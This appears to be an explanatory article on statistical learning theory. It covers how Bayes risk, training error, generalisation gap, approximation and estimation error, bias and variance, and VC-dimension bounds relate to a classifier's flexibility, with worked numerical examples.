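# The trade-off between a classifier's flexibility, its generalisation gap and its excess error over the Bayes risk

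## Bayes risk, training error, generalisation gap and excess error

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns an object to one of several classes from its measured features, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a tissue sample to malignant or benign. A learning method picks the rule from a family of candidates, usually by counting the mistakes each candidate makes on examples whose classes are known. A larger family is more likely to contain a good rule, but also more likely to contain a poor rule that happens to fit the examples. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of this problem, measures both effects relative to the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any rule could have on the problem.

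### Risk, training error and the Bayes classifier

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1. An example is a pair (x, y), where x lists the d features of an object and y is its class. The standard model assumes that the N training examples and all later examples are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, describes this assumption as "never met in practice", and Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, says it is not always true but is by far the most common one. For instance, spammers adapt to filters, so next year's email will not follow this year's distribution. The theory still needs the assumption, because nothing else in the model connects error on old examples to error on new ones.

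A classifier f maps x to a prediction f(x), either 0 or 1. Its risk is the probability that it mislabels a new example:

R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y)

The training error of a classifier f, R_train(f), is the share of the N training examples that f mislabels. Anyone with the training data can compute the training error, but the risk depends on the unknown distribution. Practitioners therefore estimate the risk on a test set, which contains examples withheld from the learning method and should, strictly speaking, be used only once.

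The hypothesis family F is the set of classifiers from which the method may pick, such as all linear classifiers, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all neural networks of a certain architecture. Its flexibility is the number of different ways its members can label a sample. A complexity parameter, such as tree depth, indexes families of growing flexibility. Empirical risk minimisation picks the member of F with the lowest training error. A classifier with zero training error interpolates the training data. Several members may tie for the lowest training error but differ in risk, which matters when F is so flexible that many members interpolate.

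If a classifier is fixed before the data are seen, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its risk. If the risk is 0.17 and N is 1,000, the training error will typically be within about 0.012 of it. But a search for the lowest training error favours classifiers whose training error fell below their risk by luck, so the chosen classifier's training error tends to underestimate its risk. The generalisation gap is the chosen classifier's risk minus its training error.

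How low could the risk go if the distribution were known? Write η(x) for the probability that an object with features x belongs to class 1. The best prediction at x is the likelier class, so the Bayes classifier predicts 1 where η(x) exceeds 1/2 and 0 where it falls short. (At exactly 1/2 the choice makes no difference.) At each x it errs with the probability of the less likely class, and the average of that over all x is the Bayes risk:

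R* = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

If half of all objects have η = 0.95 and the other half have η = 0.15, then R* = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. The Bayes risk is zero only when the features completely determine the class. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) contrasts finding the parity of a bit string, which the string determines, with classifying a recorded speech sound as voiced or unvoiced, which may be ambiguous. Neither more training examples nor a better method lowers the Bayes risk, but an additional feature might, since it changes what x is. All this assumes that every mistake is equally bad. If blocking a legitimate email is worse than letting spam through, a spam filter has a different best rule.

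### Two exact decompositions of excess error

The excess error of a classifier f is its risk minus the Bayes risk, R(f) − R*, and is never negative. Two identities split it into parts, and they are easy to confuse because both have the excess error on the left-hand side.

The approximation–estimation decomposition compares the chosen classifier, written f̂, with f_best, the member of F that has the lowest risk:

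R(f̂) − R* = (R(f̂) − R(f_best)) + (R(f_best) − R*)

excess error = estimation error + approximation error

Approximation error is the excess error that comes from confining the search to F. It depends on the family and the distribution, not on the number of examples. Estimation error is the excess error that comes from searching with only N examples, and it varies from one training set to the next. Neither can be negative. Sutherland illustrates them with a regression problem, using squared error in place of mistakes, in which polynomials are fitted to data whose true curve is a cubic. Straight lines have some approximation error and little estimation error, whereas polynomials of degree fifteen have no approximation error and a very large estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace the idea to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's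 work of the 1970s, above all a 1974 book on pattern recognition, and credit it with founding statistical learning theory.

The gap decomposition leaves the family out and goes through the training error instead:

R(f̂) − R* = (R(f̂) − R_train(f̂)) + (R_train(f̂) − R*)

excess error = generalisation gap + (training error − Bayes risk)

Subtracting the Bayes risk from both sides of the identity "risk equals training error plus gap" gives the excess error as the gap plus the difference between training error and Bayes risk. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call the identity tautological yet important. Boutin and Coupkova (2021), in *Optimality and complexity of classification by random projection*, consider a method that projects the data on n random lines, thresholds each projection and keeps the best result. They describe a trade-off between the gap and the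 difference between training error and Bayes error, both of which depend on n.

Unlike approximation error, training error minus Bayes risk can be negative. A classifier that interpolates noisy data has a training error of zero, which is below any positive Bayes risk. Excess error is never negative, so when the training error is below the Bayes risk, the generalisation gap must be at least as large as the difference between them. If the Bayes risk is 0.10, every interpolating classifier has a gap of at least 0.10, even one whose risk equals the Bayes risk.

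A wide generalisation gap therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is bad. Suppose the Bayes risk is 0.10. Classifier A, from a small family, has a training error of 0.16 and a risk of 0.17. Classifier B, from a very flexible family, has a training error of 0 and a risk of 0.13. To split each excess error into approximation and estimation error, suppose also that the best member of A's family has a risk of 0.165 and that B's family contains the Bayes classifier.

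| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.16 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Excess error | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Training error − Bayes risk | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Estimation error | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Approximation error | 0.065 | 0 |

B is the better classifier, even though its gap is thirteen times as wide as A's. Of B's gap of 0.13, 0.10 is the amount by which its training error falls below the Bayes risk, and only the remaining 0.03 is excess error. Neither the gap nor the training error is enough on its own to choose a classifier. Choosing the smaller gap would favour A, which makes four more mistakes in every hundred predictions. Choosing the lower training error would correctly favour B over A, but it would not distinguish B from other interpolating classifiers, some of which have very high risk.

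The two decompositions are related, but their terms are not equal. Under empirical risk minimisation, the training error of f̂ is no higher than that of f_best. Because f_best does not depend on the data, its average training error over many training sets equals its risk, R(f_best). The average training error of f̂ is therefore at most R(f_best). So the average gap is at least the average estimation error, and training error minus Bayes risk is on average at most the approximation error. The gap exceeds the estimation error by the same amount that training error minus Bayes risk falls below the approximation error. This amount is 0.005 for A and 0.10 for B.

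Authors use these terms differently, so readers should check each author's definitions. Hardt and Recht mention that some people call the generalisation gap "excess risk". Sutherland warns students that an earlier course at the same university used "approximation error" for the gap. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses "approximation error" for a quantity that is generally zero or negative, because the minimiser's training error falls below the lowest possible risk. Geman and colleagues use "estimation error" for a total made up of bias and variance.

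### Estimation error is at most twice the uniform gap

Estimation error involves f_best, which nobody knows, so it is hard to get hold of directly. The uniform gap offers a way round. It is the largest difference, in either direction, between risk and training error over the whole family:

G = sup over f in F of |R(f) − R_train(f)|

Boutin and Coupkova call this quantity the "generalization gap", but it belongs to the family, while the generalisation gap as defined above belongs to the one classifier that the method chose. Under empirical risk minimisation,

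R(f̂) ≤ R_train(f̂) + G ≤ R_train(f_best) + G ≤ R(f_best) + 2G

The outer steps use the definition of G, once for f̂ and once for f_best. The middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest training error in the family. Subtracting R(f_best) from both ends leaves

estimation error ≤ 2G

The factor of two is needed because training error can overstate the best classifier's risk and understate another's. Suppose every classifier in a family has a training error within 0.02 of its risk. The best has a risk of 0.20 and a training error of 0.22, and another has a risk of 0.239 and a training error of 0.219. Empirical risk minimisation picks the second, so the estimation error is 0.039, just under twice 0.02.

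Sutherland's version of the proof separates the overfitting of f̂ from the "underfitting" of f_best. The first is usually harder to bound. Because f_best does not depend on the data, the ordinary law of large numbers is enough to control its term. But the method chose f̂ using the same data used to measure its error, so the proof bounds the worst case over the family.

Current theory still starts from this inequality. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a survey by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the version for a training algorithm that may not reach the lowest training error in the family. On average, excess error is at most the sum of the approximation error, twice the average uniform gap, and the optimisation error, which is how far the algorithm's training error is above that minimum. Bounds on G, which grow with the flexibility of the family and shrink as N grows, therefore give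 bounds on excess error.

A small uniform gap guarantees a small estimation error, but the estimation error can be small even when the uniform gap is large. The uniform gap of B's family is at least 0.13, so the inequality allows an estimation error of 0.26 or more, although the true figure is 0.03. Coin-flip labels are an extreme case. If y is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever x is, every classifier has a risk of exactly 1/2, so the estimation error is always zero. But a family flexible enough to interpolate the sample contains a classifier with a training error of 0 and a risk of 1/2, so its uniform gap is at least 1/2. Hardt and Recht describe a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of images in ten classes, in which the experimenters replaced the training labels with random ones. A standard neural network still reached zero training loss, while its error on test images rose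 to 90%, the same as guessing. No classifier can have an error below 90% when the labels are pure chance over ten classes, so the network had a gap of about 90 points and no excess error.

A theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, presented in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), states that empirical risk minimisation is consistent if and only if the uniform gap shrinks to zero. This is compatible with the point above because the theorem needs a stricter definition of consistency than the usual one, in which the risk of the chosen classifier approaches the lowest in the family as N grows. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes how Vapnik had to exclude "trivial" cases, such as a family in which one member has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example. Minimisation finds that member at once, however badly the training errors of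 the rest track their risks. Vapnik's remedy, strict consistency, requires the lowest training error to approach the lowest risk, both in the whole family and after removing all members with risk below any chosen cut-off. A flexible family fails this test on coin-flip labels, because its lowest training error stays at 0 while its lowest risk is 1/2. Under strict consistency the equivalence holds, with a one-sided uniform gap that counts only the cases where risk exceeds training error.

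### Why bias and variance are a different split

Many textbooks explain the same trade-off with bias and variance. Geman and colleagues brought that pair of terms into machine learning in 1992, for regression, where the task is to predict a number and the penalty is the squared error. Imagine training the same method on many training sets of the same size and averaging its predictions at each x. Then

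expected risk = noise + bias + variance

The noise is the spread of y around its mean at x, which no method can remove. Bias is the squared distance from the averaged prediction to that mean, and variance is the spread of individual predictions around their average. "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" describes the trade-off between the two. A rigid model is probably wrong and so has high bias, while a method that assumes almost nothing has high variance and needs a prohibitively large training set. The paper also concluded that the feedforward networks of its day were largely inadequate for hard perception problems, but much larger networks later proved this wrong.

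The resemblance to approximation and estimation error is obvious, and Brown and Ali collected well over a dozen papers, theses and lecture notes that treat the two pairs as equivalent or nearly so. They are not. The approximation–estimation decomposition measures everything from f_best, which is a member of the family. Bias and variance measure everything from the averaged model, which need not be a member. For squared error and a wider class of losses known as Bregman divergences, Brown and Ali prove how the two fit together:

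bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = estimation variance + optimisation error

Estimation bias is the risk of the averaged model minus the risk of f_best. Estimation variance is the expected risk of the empirical risk minimiser minus the risk of the averaged model. The two add up to the expected estimation error, so estimation error contributes to bias as well as variance. In ordinary least-squares regression the estimation bias is zero and the bias-variance and approximation-estimation decompositions coincide, which may be why people confuse them.

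Elsewhere the estimation bias can be negative. Regression stumps, for example, are step functions with a single jump. The average of a stump that jumps at 1.6 and one that jumps at 2.1 has two jumps, so it is not a stump, and it may fit better than any stump can. Brown and Ali found a negative estimation bias in an experiment with regression trees, trained on 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 points each. Past a depth of six the bias was zero because the negative estimation bias cancelled an approximation error that was still above zero. Bias is thus an unreliable guide to flexibility, although most people would read zero bias as a sign that the trees were flexible enough to capture the true curve. When the estimation bias is negative, the estimation variance must be at least as large in magnitude, because the total estimation error cannot be below zero.

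The split into noise, bias and variance does not carry over from squared error to misclassification error. Suppose that, at some x, class 1 has probability 0.9, and that 60% of training sets lead to the prediction 1 and 40% to the prediction 0. The majority prediction is right and errs with probability 0.1, while the average error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so disagreement between training sets adds 0.32. If only 40% lead to the prediction 1, the majority prediction is wrong and errs with probability 0.9, while the average error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, so the same amount of disagreement removes 0.32. Variation around the average prediction always increases expected squared error. Disagreement increases misclassification error where the majority is right but reduces it where the majority is wrong, so no variance term that ignores the labels can be correct in both cases.

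Several researchers proposed substitutes in the 1990s and 2000s, but each involved some compromise, and Brown and Ali listed as an open question exactly which losses allow a proper decomposition. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answered this question for continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the label. Apart from changes of variable, only the Bregman divergences qualify, and squared error is the only symmetric one. Heskes concludes that counting mistakes has no such decomposition, as the calculation above confirms for a single x.

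A weaker identity still holds for classification, which Brown and Ali adapt from earlier work by the statistician Gareth James. It replaces the averaged model with the majority vote over training sets and splits excess error into the excess error of that vote (the "bias-effect") and the change in risk from using a single trained classifier instead of the vote (the "variance-effect"). In the example where the majority is wrong, the bias-effect is 0.8 and the variance-effect is −0.32. The two effects always sum to the excess error, but the variance-effect can be negative. The vote can also lie outside the family, as an average of stumps can. For example, a majority vote over linear classifiers generally has a boundary that is not a straight line. The approximation–estimation decomposition holds for any loss, including counted mistakes, without these changes.

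## Why a more flexible family fits better, down to the Bayes risk and below

Some sequences of families are nested, meaning that each family contains the one before it. Examples are decision trees of depth at most 1, 2, 3 and so on, and classifiers that use the sign of a polynomial of degree at most 1, 2, 3 and so on. A larger family includes every classifier in the smaller ones, so as the family grows, its lowest risk cannot rise, and neither can its lowest training error on any given training set. The Bayes risk does not depend on the family, so approximation error cannot rise either.

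As the families become more flexible, the lowest risk within them can't fall below the Bayes risk R*, because no classifier has a lower risk. If every family in the sequence ignores a feature that matters, the lowest risk levels off above R*. The lowest training error can fall to zero, whatever the Bayes risk.

Only the minima are sure to fall as the family grows. The risk of the classifier that the method picks can rise, and an algorithm that fails to find the minimum training error may return a deeper tree with a higher training error than a shallower one.

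### What it costs to disagree with the Bayes classifier

How good must a family be for its approximation error to be small? Write f* for the Bayes classifier. At a point x, predicting 1 errs with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting 0 errs with probability η(x), where η(x) is the probability of class 1 at x. These differ by |2η(x) − 1|. Where a classifier f agrees with f*, the two err equally often. Where it disagrees, f has made the worse choice and errs more often by exactly that difference. Averaging over all x gives

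R(f) − R* = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) ≠ f*(x)} ]

where the last factor is 1 if f and f* disagree at x and 0 if they agree. Rigollet and Weed (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, derive the formula step by step and point out that nothing inside the average can be negative, which proves that no classifier beats f*.

The factor |2η(x) − 1| is the excess error from disagreeing with f* at x. It is 0.9 where η is 0.95, but only 0.04 where η is 0.52. At the boundary between the regions where f* predicts 0 and 1, η often passes smoothly through 1/2, so the factor falls to zero there. Placing such a boundary slightly wrong therefore adds very little excess error.

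An example from Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi's *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* makes this easy to compute. A student who studies x hours a week passes a course with probability x/(c + x). Suppose c is 10 and study time is uniformly distributed between 0 and 40 hours. The Bayes classifier f* predicts a pass above 10 hours, and the Bayes risk is 0.306 because study time predicts the result poorly. Moving the threshold to 12 hours gives a classifier that disagrees with f* on 5% of students but has an excess error of only 0.0023. With the threshold at 20 hours, it disagrees on 25% of students and the excess error is 0.047. Five times as many disagreements produce about twenty times the excess error, because the extra ones lie further from the boundary.

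The same reasoning shows what to do with an estimate of η. Suppose a function g approximates η, and a classifier predicts 1 wherever g exceeds 1/2. This classifier can disagree with f* at x only if g(x) and η(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, in which case g is off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|. It follows that

excess error ≤ 2 E|η(x) − g(x)|

An approximation that is off by 0.05 on average therefore gives an excess error of at most 0.10, and usually much less, because small errors in g don't change the predicted class where η is far from 1/2. A family has a small approximation error if its members can approximate any η, or can match f* outside a small region.

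### Families that can approach any Bayes classifier

The simplest such family cuts the feature space into a grid and gives each cell one label. The best labelling gives each cell its more likely class, and its risk is the Bayes risk when the cell is the only feature. Halving the side of every cell refines the grid, so the families are nested. As the cells shrink, the average of η over a cell approaches the value of η at most points inside it, so, by the inequality above, the approximation error goes to zero for any distribution. The drawback is that each halving multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, where d is the number of features.

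Decision trees also cut the space into cells, by splitting on one feature at a time. A tree of depth m has at most 2^m cells, and a deep enough tree can reproduce any finite grid. A tree can also place its splits where the two classes meet and leave the rest of the space in large cells.

Polynomials take a little more work, because a polynomial is continuous and a classifier jumps from one label to the other. Two classical theorems close the gap, and Boutin and Coupkova combine them as follows. Code the labels of f* as −1 and 1. Lusin's theorem supplies a continuous function that equals f* everywhere except on a set of volume as small as one likes. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then supplies a polynomial that stays within, say, 1/2 of that continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Outside the small set the polynomial has the same sign as f*, so all of its excess error comes from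 inside the set. That excess is at most the volume of the set times the highest value of the class densities, each weighted by how common its class is. Restricting the argument to a bounded region loses almost nothing, since a large enough ball holds all but a sliver of the probability. (Boutin and Coupkova go on to draw the polynomial's coefficients at random.)

Sometimes a finite degree is enough to bring the approximation error to zero. With one feature, the sign of a polynomial of degree k can switch at most k times, so if f* switches three times, degree 3 is enough and higher degrees don't help.

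Neural networks can do the same with a single hidden layer. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed that weighted sums of units can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a cube. Each unit applies the same S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the features. The proof is by contradiction. If the sums could not get close to some continuous function, one could spread positive and negative weight over the cube, not zero everywhere, so that every unit integrates to zero against it. A unit approaches a step across a plane as it is made steeper, so every half-space would have to carry zero total weight. Only the weighting that is zero everywhere has that property.

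Lusin's theorem extends the result from continuous functions to any measurable decision regions. The network's output is continuous, so it must get some points near the jump wrong, but their total volume can be arbitrarily small.

Excess error depends on probability rather than volume, though, and if the data lie on a thin surface, a region with almost no volume can hold much of the probability. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a version that holds for every distribution of the features and also allows hard-threshold units. They concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. These correspond roughly to estimation error (plus any error the training algorithm adds), approximation error and the Bayes risk.

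These theorems give no reason to prefer one family over another, since grids, trees, polynomials and networks all pass the test. They also don't specify how large a family a problem needs. Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and Hornik and colleagues do not specify the number of units. In practice, the families differ in how fast the approximation error falls, which depends on the problem.

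### Decision trees on a problem with a known answer

Approximation error is usually impossible to compute, because doing so requires the true distribution. Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, therefore uses an artificial problem whose distribution is known. Points fall uniformly on a unit square. Below the diagonal a point is orange with probability 0.9 and blue otherwise, and above the diagonal the probabilities are reversed. The Bayes classifier has the diagonal as its boundary and a risk of 0.1. The complexity parameter is the depth of a decision tree whose splits are all horizontal or vertical, so no tree can reproduce the diagonal exactly.

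Here |2η(x) − 1| is 0.8 everywhere, so the excess error of any classifier is 0.8 times the area on which it disagrees with the diagonal rule. The best tree of depth 1 cuts the square down the middle and mislabels two triangles that cover a quarter of it, so the approximation error is 0.2 and the risk is 0.3. Deeper trees approximate the diagonal with a staircase. At depth m the staircase mislabels 2^m triangles with a total area of 1/2^(m+1), so the approximation error is 0.4/2^m, which halves with every extra level. Adding the Bayes risk of 0.1 gives risks of 0.2 at depth 2 and 0.15 at depth 3, which match Rosenberg's figures for the best possible trees.

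A misplaced boundary also adds more error here than in the student example, because the probability of orange jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the diagonal without passing through values near 1/2. Each unit of area between the boundary and the diagonal adds the full 0.8 to the excess error.

Rosenberg then fitted trees to 1,024 examples and measured their risk. The last column is the fitted tree's risk minus the best risk at that depth. It combines estimation error with optimisation error, because the algorithm may not find the tree with the lowest training error. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

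| Depth | Best risk | Approximation error | Risk of fitted tree | Estimation + optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.144 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.106 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.162 | 0.061 |

At depth 3 most of the excess error is approximation error, while at depth 8 nearly all of it comes from the limited sample. The fitted risk is lowest at depth 4, but the difference between depths 4 and 6 is smaller than the margins Rosenberg reports (0.005 and 0.007), so the best depth could be 4, 5 or 6. The dip in the last column from depth 3 to depth 4 is also within the margins, but the rise by depth 8 is too large to put down to chance.

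More data changes which depth is best. The depth-8 tree has a risk of 0.146 with 2,048 examples and 0.121 with 8,192. The second figure is below 0.125, the lowest risk any depth-4 tree can reach, however much data it is trained on.

### How training error gets below the Bayes risk

A practitioner with real data sees only the training error, which is an optimistic measure of risk. On average, the lowest training error in the family is at most R(f_best), the lowest risk in the family. As the family grows, R(f_best) falls toward R*, so the expected training error soon cannot be much higher than R*.

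For a partition classifier, the shortfall in training error comes from choosing each cell's label to fit the training data. The best label on that data is the majority label, and the errors are the minority examples. Devroye and colleagues observe that the average of the smaller of two counts is at most the smaller of their averages, which proves that the expected training error is at most the lowest true error the partition allows. In a cell where η is 0.9, a single training example always gives zero training error. Two examples have different labels with probability 0.18, in which case one is misclassified, so the expected training error is 0.09. It rises toward the true error of 0.10 as the number of examples grows.

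Suppose that η is 0.9 everywhere. The Bayes classifier then predicts 1 for every object, and even a partition with a single cell contains it. The best risk is therefore 0.10 for every partition, but the lowest training error still falls as the partition gets finer. For a large sample spread over equally likely cells, it averages 0.0998 with a mean of ten examples per cell, 0.058 with a mean of one example per cell, and 0.009 with ten cells per example.

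Training error reaches zero once the family can separate every training point from the others, provided that no two examples have the same features but different labels. A tree can give each example its own leaf. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can take any chosen values at N distinct points, and Hornik and colleagues show that a network with N hidden units can too. In practice, large networks can reach zero training error on almost any data set, according to Thomas Nagler's 2024 lecture notes, *Statistical Learning Theory*.

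If the labels contain no noise, the Bayes risk is zero, so one would hope for zero training error. Even then, zero training error does not guarantee a low risk. Devroye and colleagues construct a case in which every label is 1 and the partition has twice as many equally likely cells as there are examples. At least half the cells are empty, and if the rule predicts 0 in empty cells, its training error is zero but its risk is at least 1/2.

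With noisy labels, a classifier that fits the training set better than the Bayes classifier f* does so by fitting noise. Suppose that f makes fewer training mistakes than f*. With two classes, exactly one classifier is right wherever they disagree on a training example, so f must be right on more than half of these disagreements. But f is right there only because the recorded label is the less likely one for those features. On new objects with the same features as any of these examples, f* would be right more often than f.

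How much this harms prediction depends on how far the exceptions spread. With η still 0.9 everywhere, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, has zero training error because each training example is its own closest one. For a new object it copies a 0 with probability 0.1, and each such disagreement with f* raises the probability of error from 0.1 to 0.9, so its excess error is 0.08 and its risk is 0.18. A classifier that predicts 1 everywhere except exactly at the training points labelled 0 also has zero training error. If the features are continuous, a new object almost never lands on one of those points, so this classifier's risk is 0.10, equal to the Bayes risk. It is contrived, but some methods that interpolate in practice come close to it.

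A classifier can fit noise even while its training error is above the Bayes risk. If R* is 0.10, a training error of 0.12 might come from a classifier that adds 0.05 to its error by missing real structure and removes 0.03 by fitting noise. A training error slightly below the Bayes risk doesn't prove that a classifier has fitted noise either, because the Bayes classifier's own training error varies from sample to sample. When R* is 0.10 and N is 1,024, it typically varies by about 0.009 either way, so even the Bayes classifier could have a training error of 0.095.

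## Why a more flexible family has a wider generalisation gap

A learning method can fit noise just by trying many candidates and keeping the best, even if every candidate is useless. Suppose that each of M classifiers ignores x and guesses by tossing a fair coin, so that each has a risk of exactly 1/2. On N training examples, a single guesser has a training error of about 1/2, give or take 1/(2√N). The lowest training error among all M is on average about

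1/2 − √(ln M / (2N))

With N = 200 and M = 1,000 the formula gives 0.37, which is a lower bound. The true average is nearer 0.39, so the winner labels about 123 of the 200 examples correctly. A single guesser would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts, but here a thousand guessers tried. The winner's risk is still 1/2, so its generalisation gap is about 0.11, all of it due to selection. Sutherland describes overfitting this way, saying that if the family is too complicated, the method picks a classifier that "seems good by chance".

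The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from a thousand guessers to a million lowers the formula's value from 0.37 to 0.31. More data weakens the effect, and with a thousand guessers and 20,000 examples the value is 0.49.

Unlike the members of this family, those of real families are not independent guessers, and there are usually infinitely many of them. The uniform gap G, the largest difference between risk and training error over the family, still cannot fall when the family grows, because a maximum over more classifiers cannot be smaller. The rest of the theory is about how fast G rises.

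### One classifier, then many

The starting point is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a classifier f chosen before anyone sees the data,

P(|R(f) − R_train(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t) to the exponential of the deviation. Because the examples are independent, the mean of that exponential is a product of N factors, one per example, and each factor is close to 1.

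The exponential in Hoeffding's inequality matters when the bound has to cover many classifiers at once. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, also bounds the probability that a fixed classifier's training error differs from its true error by more than 0.1. With 1,000 examples, Chebyshev's bound is 0.025 and Hoeffding's is 0.000000004. Either is small enough for one classifier. To cover a million classifiers, we multiply each bound by a million, which gives 0.004 for Hoeffding's but 25,000 for Chebyshev's, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

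Setting the right-hand side equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of f is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its risk. For 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.096.

The margin does not cover the winner among the thousand guessers, whose training error is typically 0.11 below its risk. Each guesser has its own small set of samples on which the margin fails. On any given sample, it fails for about six of the thousand, and roughly three of those have a training error that is too low. Minimising training error selects one of those three. Olivier Bousquet's 2003 lectures, also titled *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the extreme case. For any sample, there is a function that labels every training example correctly and every other object wrongly. If no new object ever coincides with a training example, its gap is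 1. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for that function, but only for samples that were not used to choose it.

The remedy is to ask for a margin that holds for every classifier at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Applied to M classifiers, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2N))

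For the thousand guessers this bound is 0.163, while the actual 95th percentile of G is about 0.14. The union bound is fairly tight here because the guessers are independent. It is very loose when many classifiers are nearly the same, such as trees that differ in one small leaf, because their unlucky samples mostly coincide and the sum counts them more than once.

The number of examples the bound requires grows only logarithmically with the number of classifiers, M. For a uniform gap of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, it requires about 2,100 examples with a thousand classifiers and 3,500 with a million. Bousquet points out that log M is, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to specify one member of the family.

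That reading suggests a refinement in which different classifiers get different margins. Before seeing the data, assign each classifier a weight p(f), with the weights summing to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the family satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_train(f) + √((ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier of weight 1/2 has a margin of 0.043 and one of weight one in a million has a margin of 0.092. This version allows an infinite list of classifiers, and it gives a tighter guarantee if the method chooses a classifier with a large weight. The weights must be fixed before looking at the data, because choosing them afterwards brings back the selection effect.

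### Infinite families and the ghost sample

Most families, such as the straight lines in the plane, contain uncountably many classifiers, so ln M is infinite and the union bound gives no finite limit on the gap. On any given N points, though, the lines produce only finitely many labellings, and two lines that produce the same labelling have the same training error.

The growth function S(N) is the largest number of labellings that the family can produce on N points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) introduced it in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* with three examples. Rules of the form "predict 1 if x is at most a", on a single feature, produce N + 1 labellings, one for each place where the cut can fall. (Allowing the cut to work in either direction gives 2N, the count for thresholding a projection.) If the rule may predict 1 on any open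 subset of an interval, all 2^N labellings are possible. In the third example, half-spaces, each data point defines a hyperplane in the space of weight vectors. Weight vectors in the same region between the hyperplanes label the sample alike, so the number of labellings equals the number of regions.

S(N) cannot simply replace M in the union bound, because two classifiers can agree on all the training points and still have different risks. A labelling of those points therefore determines the training error but not the risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by comparing the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of N examples from the same distribution, now usually called a ghost sample. The argument has four steps.

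1. Suppose that some classifier's training error is more than ε away from its risk. The ghost sample played no part in singling out that classifier, so, by Chebyshev's inequality, its error on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its risk with probability at least 1/2, as long as N ≥ 2/ε². In that case its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. So the probability that G exceeds ε is at most twice the probability that some classifier's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.
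2. The risk has now dropped out. Everything depends on 2N points, on which the family produces at most S(2N) labellings.
3. Drawing two samples of N is the same as drawing 2N examples and dealing them at random into two halves. For one labelling, the mistakes among the 2N examples do not change with the deal, and a random deal rarely puts many more of them in one half. The error rates of the halves differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²N/8).
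4. The union bound over S(2N) labellings finishes the proof.

The result is

P(G > ε) ≤ 4 S(2N) exp(−ε²N/8)

The bound holds for every distribution. If S(2N) = 2^(2N), the factor in front grows faster than the exponential shrinks, so the bound is useless. If S grows more slowly than any exponential, the generalisation gap G goes to zero as N grows.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that, for a given distribution, the uniform gap goes to zero if and only if E[log L]/N goes to zero, where L is the number of labellings the family produces on a random sample of size N. Even a family with the largest possible growth function can meet this condition. For example, if the features take only ten values, no family can produce more than 2^10 labellings on any sample, so log L stays bounded and the uniform gap goes to zero even for the family of all classifiers.

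### VC dimension

The growth function is hard to calculate for most families, but it can behave in only two ways. A family shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension V, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Up to N = V the growth function is 2^N. Beyond that point it is at most a polynomial:

S(N) ≤ C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,V) ≤ (eN/V)^V

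where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of N. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that there is no middle ground between 2^N and a polynomial, with an exponent one higher than necessary. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah separately published the sharp form in 1972, and it is now known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

The proof is by induction on the number of points, N. The number of labellings the family can produce on all N points equals the number it can produce on the first N − 1, plus the number of those that it can extend both ways, with a 0 and with a 1 on the last point. By induction, the first number is at most the sum above with N − 1 in place of N. The labellings counted in the second number cannot include every labelling of any V points, because the family would then shatter those points together with the last one, making V + 1. So the second number is at most the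 same sum with both N and V reduced by one. By Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, these two bounds add up to the stated one.

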